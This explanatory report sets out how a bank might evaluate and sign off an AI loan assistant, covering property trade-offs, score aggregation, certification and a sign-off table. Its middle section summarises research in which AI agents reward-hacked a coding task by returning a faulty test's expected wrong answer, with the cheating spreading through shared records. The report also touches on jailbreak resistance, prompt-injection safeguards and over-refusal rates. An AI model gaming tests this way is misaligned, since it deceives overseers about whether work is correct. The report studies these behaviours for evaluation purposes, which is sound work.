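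Developers have made AI systems safer without making them refuse more legitimate requests. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, the score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 70.5 for Claude 3.5 to 98.5 for Claude 4.5, and the score for answering harmless requests rose from 67.2 to 82.3. Qi and colleagues added two safeguards to an agent: a marker to make it treat text from its tools as untrusted data, and a gate that blocked high-risk actions until someone confirmed them. Violations fell from four to one in 24 scenarios, with no new refusals of legitimate requests, though Qi and colleagues could easily have missed a small increase in refusals with so few scenarios.

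Other conflicts depend on the training method. Deniz and colleagues examined distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. One method cut a model's score for resisting altered inputs from 56.9 to 2.6. Another method, tested on the same two base models, did much less damage to one and improved the other.

Researchers do not yet know how far better methods can improve both accuracy and resistance to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST calls this an "open research problem". The bank can't wait for the answer, but if its full test suite reveals a loss, it can ask engineers to try another method before accepting the loss.

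### Sound parts, unsound whole

Suppose an applicant uploads a weekly payslip for $1,200. The language model correctly extracts "$1,200", and the ranking model correctly ranks applicants by monthly income. Each passes its own test, but together they treat a weekly wage as a monthly one and send the applicant to the bottom of the queue. Only a test of the whole process, from payslip to place in the queue, would reveal the fault.

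Cases are harder when the parts influence one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. Agents could also cheat, which their instructions forbade, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

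When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents using this model into teams with a shared record of submissions, in which an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

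Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. Cheating also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

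These rates may not apply to other systems, because most of the agents used one model, every task contained a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments show that a low rate of cheating when an agent works alone does not guarantee a low rate in a team. If the bank used several agents to prepare applications, it would have to test them together, with access to one another's graded work. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

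*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can rely on an agent whose work they never see. For example, a developer approves a design once, and other agents then write code based on it. The loan officers are in a similar position, because they see the queue but not the figures that the language model extracted from each payslip.

V and colleagues also identify three dependencies between properties:

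- An output has to fit its context before it can do its job. A correct general account of early repayment is wrong for a loan with special terms.
- The harm from a failure depends on whether people can trace it. If nobody can tell which step produced a wrong figure, the bank will take longer to find and correct the other files it affected.
- Checking an output is worth less if the system is unstable, as with a ranking that changes on every run.

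These dependencies were derived by reasoning, without data on how strong they are. They are mainly useful to the bank for deciding what to test first. It should check consistency early, because an inconsistent system needs more runs in every other test.

### Averages, minimums, floors and profiles

Suppose the bank is choosing between two assistants. Assistant A scores 0.95 for security, 0.95 for privacy and 0.50 for fairness. Assistant B scores 0.80 for all three.

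| Method | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Floor of 0.75 for every property | Fail | Pass |
| Floors of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.45 | Pass | Fail |
| Unmerged profile | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

As with maturity scores, an average can hide a serious weakness behind strengths. Weights don't remove this problem. If fairness has weight *w* and the other two properties share the rest equally, A's score is 0.95 − 0.45*w*. A scores higher than B only if *w* is below one third, so whoever sets the weight determines the ranking.

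Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights for different uses, such as healthcare and programming. Among the top 15 models, 27% of pairwise orderings reversed between one set and another, and GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places. When they tried 10,000 random sets of weights, the broad tiers stayed fairly stable. An average can therefore help the bank draw up a shortlist, but it is a poor way to choose the best model.

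The minimum fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But it depends only on the worst result, so an assistant that scored 0.51 on all three properties would beat A. The minimum is also sensitive to chance. If three properties each have a true score of 0.80 and the bank tests each on 100 cases, the lowest measured score will average about 0.77.

Both methods assume that a given score means the same thing for every property. A score of 0.95 might be excellent for answering questions, while a privacy score of 0.95 could mean that one conversation in 20 leaks someone's income. Floors avoid this problem because the bank sets each one in the property's own units, such as leaks per thousand conversations. Passing one floor also can't make up for failing another. However, floors don't show how far a system exceeds them, and the bank still has to justify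 the floors it chooses, because the last two sets in the table give opposite verdicts.

Reporting a separate score for each property keeps information that a single score loses. In the study by Qi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-oss-20B had nearly the same risk-weighted failure scores, 0.407 and 0.418. But the Llama model passed every robustness scenario, while GPT-oss-20B passed 60%. On the 18 social and ethical scenarios, GPT-oss-20B passed nine and the Llama model five. A bank worried about hidden text in payslips could reasonably choose the Llama model, while one worried about discriminatory requests could reasonably choose GPT-oss-20B.

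Qi and colleagues also check whether one system is at least as good as another on every property and better on at least one. If so, the buyer can reject the weaker system without weighting the properties, assuming the differences are not due to chance. Neither A nor B passes this check against the other, so the bank has to decide which properties matter more. It should apply its floors first, then compare the profiles of the remaining systems.

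### The case for a certificate

Customers and investors can't read the bank's whole folder, and may want an independent body to summarise it in a certificate. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for such a certificate. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. A company that spends heavily on safety then gets little in return. In a survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

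Papakonstantinou and colleagues set five requirements for a certification scheme. It should produce comparable results, examine systems in use as well as models, measure benefits alongside risks, be independent of the AI industry, and give buyers a signal they can understand. They reviewed ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

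One objection to certification is that the measurements it needs do not exist yet. Those proposing certification reply that leading developers already produce safety evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify. This answers the objection for a basic certificate. Higher tiers would require evidence of benefit, and those proposing them acknowledge that no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit exist.

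Critics may also prefer regulation, which has democratic authority and legal force. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification as a complement to it that can operate while legislators catch up. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law that combines the two by creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against goals set by the state.

Buyers may care more about price than about certification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a certificate will have little effect unless procurement departments, investors or insurers use it. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary security standard that became hard for suppliers to avoid once large customers began asking for it.

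Certifiers may also become too close to the industry. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it examines has a reason to be lenient. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent verdicts.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues' use of green building certificates as a model needs more care. Under the LEED rating system, a building earns points for energy, water, materials and other qualities, and can be certified without a perfect score on any of them. Good insulation may reasonably make up for wasteful taps, but an AI system that leaks people's incomes can't make up for it by explaining its decisions clearly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do want a minimum standard for risk as well as tiers. That standard should apply to each property separately, and the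 certifier should publish the profile behind the certificate.

### What gets tested gets the effort

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that measuring benefits would encourage companies to provide them, because organisations invest in what gets measured. By the same reasoning, whatever a certificate omits may lose investment. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a worker has several tasks and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others.

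Some evidence fits this worry. Kini and colleagues looked at the published evaluations of eight models or groups of models and counted five that covered safety, three that covered bias and none that covered privacy. GPT-5 was among the eight, and its privacy score fell in tests by Deniz and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the lack of a published privacy test caused the fall, since developers may test privacy without reporting it, and changes in training could also have lowered the score.

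Testing less would not help, because engineers would have no results to guide their work on any property. The bank can keep test scores out of bonuses and reserve perhaps a fifth of its testers' time for problems that are not on the list.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In *Wasabi*, Singh and Singh (2022) adapt a well-known model of trust between people and organisations. In that model, a trustworthy party has ability (it can do the job), benevolence (it looks after the interests of those who rely on it) and integrity (it respects relevant values and norms). They argue that the usual lists of properties concentrate on ability, cover parts of integrity such as fairness, and neglect benevolence.

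Singh and Singh support the model with court cases. In one, the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto ruptured in a crash and the car caught fire. The court awarded compensation for the defective design, which they treat as a failure of ability. It also awarded punitive damages, which they attribute to Ford's failure to disclose the danger, a failure of integrity.

The loan assistant could have the same kind of gap. It might quote every rate correctly, keep applicants' incomes private and treat applicants from all districts alike, while steering them towards larger loans than they need. The bank's table of possible failures doesn't include this, so the criticism is correct about that table.

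The bank can still use lists. Singh and Singh want to supplement them, and they map properties to the three qualities by intuition. Testers can also derive specific tests from benevolence. They could invent 300 applicants who each need a stated sum, and count how often the assistant suggests borrowing more. An inspector could check whether the bank's instructions to the assistant mention sales targets. For integrity, an auditor could check whether the bank told past customers about errors that had cost them money.

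These checks can't establish good intentions. But Singh and Singh apply their model to the people, rules and software together, so much of the benevolence applicants need has to come from the bank. Adding "steers applicants towards unnecessary debt" to the table, with the head of lending as owner, would deal with much of the problem.

### Signing off the loan assistant

The bank's final document should keep different kinds of evidence apart. NIST's *Measure*, part of its guidance on managing AI risks, asks organisations to document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. A shortened sign-off for version 4 of the loan assistant might look like this:

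| Evidence | Subject | Finding | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | False repayment terms | None in 300 conversations; rate below about 1% | Questions unlike last year's |
| Tested | Refusal of harmless questions | 6 of 400; rate below about 3%, against a limit of 4% | Topics missing from the sample |
| Tested | Suggestions to borrow more than needed | 2 of 300; rate below about 2.1%, against a limit of 3% | Subtler pressure to borrow |
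| Tested | Hidden text in payslips | Two testers failed to change the queue in three weeks | Methods they did not try |
| Tested | Reliable applicants wrongly flagged | 9% in group A and 7% in group B; gap below about 3.4 points, against a limit of 5 | People the bank never lent to |
| Tested | Stopping the chat | Offline after 41 minutes in a drill, against a limit of 60 | Willingness to stop a profitable service |
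| Inspected | Deletion of applicants' files | One backup was missing from the list; staff have added it | Copies that nobody knows about |
| Inspected | Vendor's contract | The vendor must give 30 days' notice of model changes | Whether the vendor will comply |
| Argued | No applicant can obtain another's income through the chat | The auditor found no unanswered objection | The vendor's promise not to train on chats |
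| Unknown | Ranking in a severe recession | No comparable data | How badly it would perform |
| Unknown | Effects across lenders | No access to other lenders' results | Whether the same people wait longer everywhere |

The bounds in the table have 95% confidence. The figures for wrongly flagged applicants are based on 2,000 past borrowers from each group, all of whom repaid. The bank set all the limits before testing began.

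The officer checks each tested item against its own limit instead of adding up the rows, and a failure on any one blocks the launch. For the inspected and argued items, the officer records who examined the evidence and who could challenge it. The unknown items have no score, so the senior responsible owner has to decide whether the bank can accept them and how to limit any harm that results.

In this case, the officer approves the assistant for 5% of applicants for six months. The approval ends early if the vendor changes the language model. If unemployment rises by two percentage points, loan officers will stop using the ranking and read applications in order of arrival until the bank has tested the model on new data. The head of lending objects that reading in order of arrival will make urgent cases wait longer, and the officer records the objection next to the signature.
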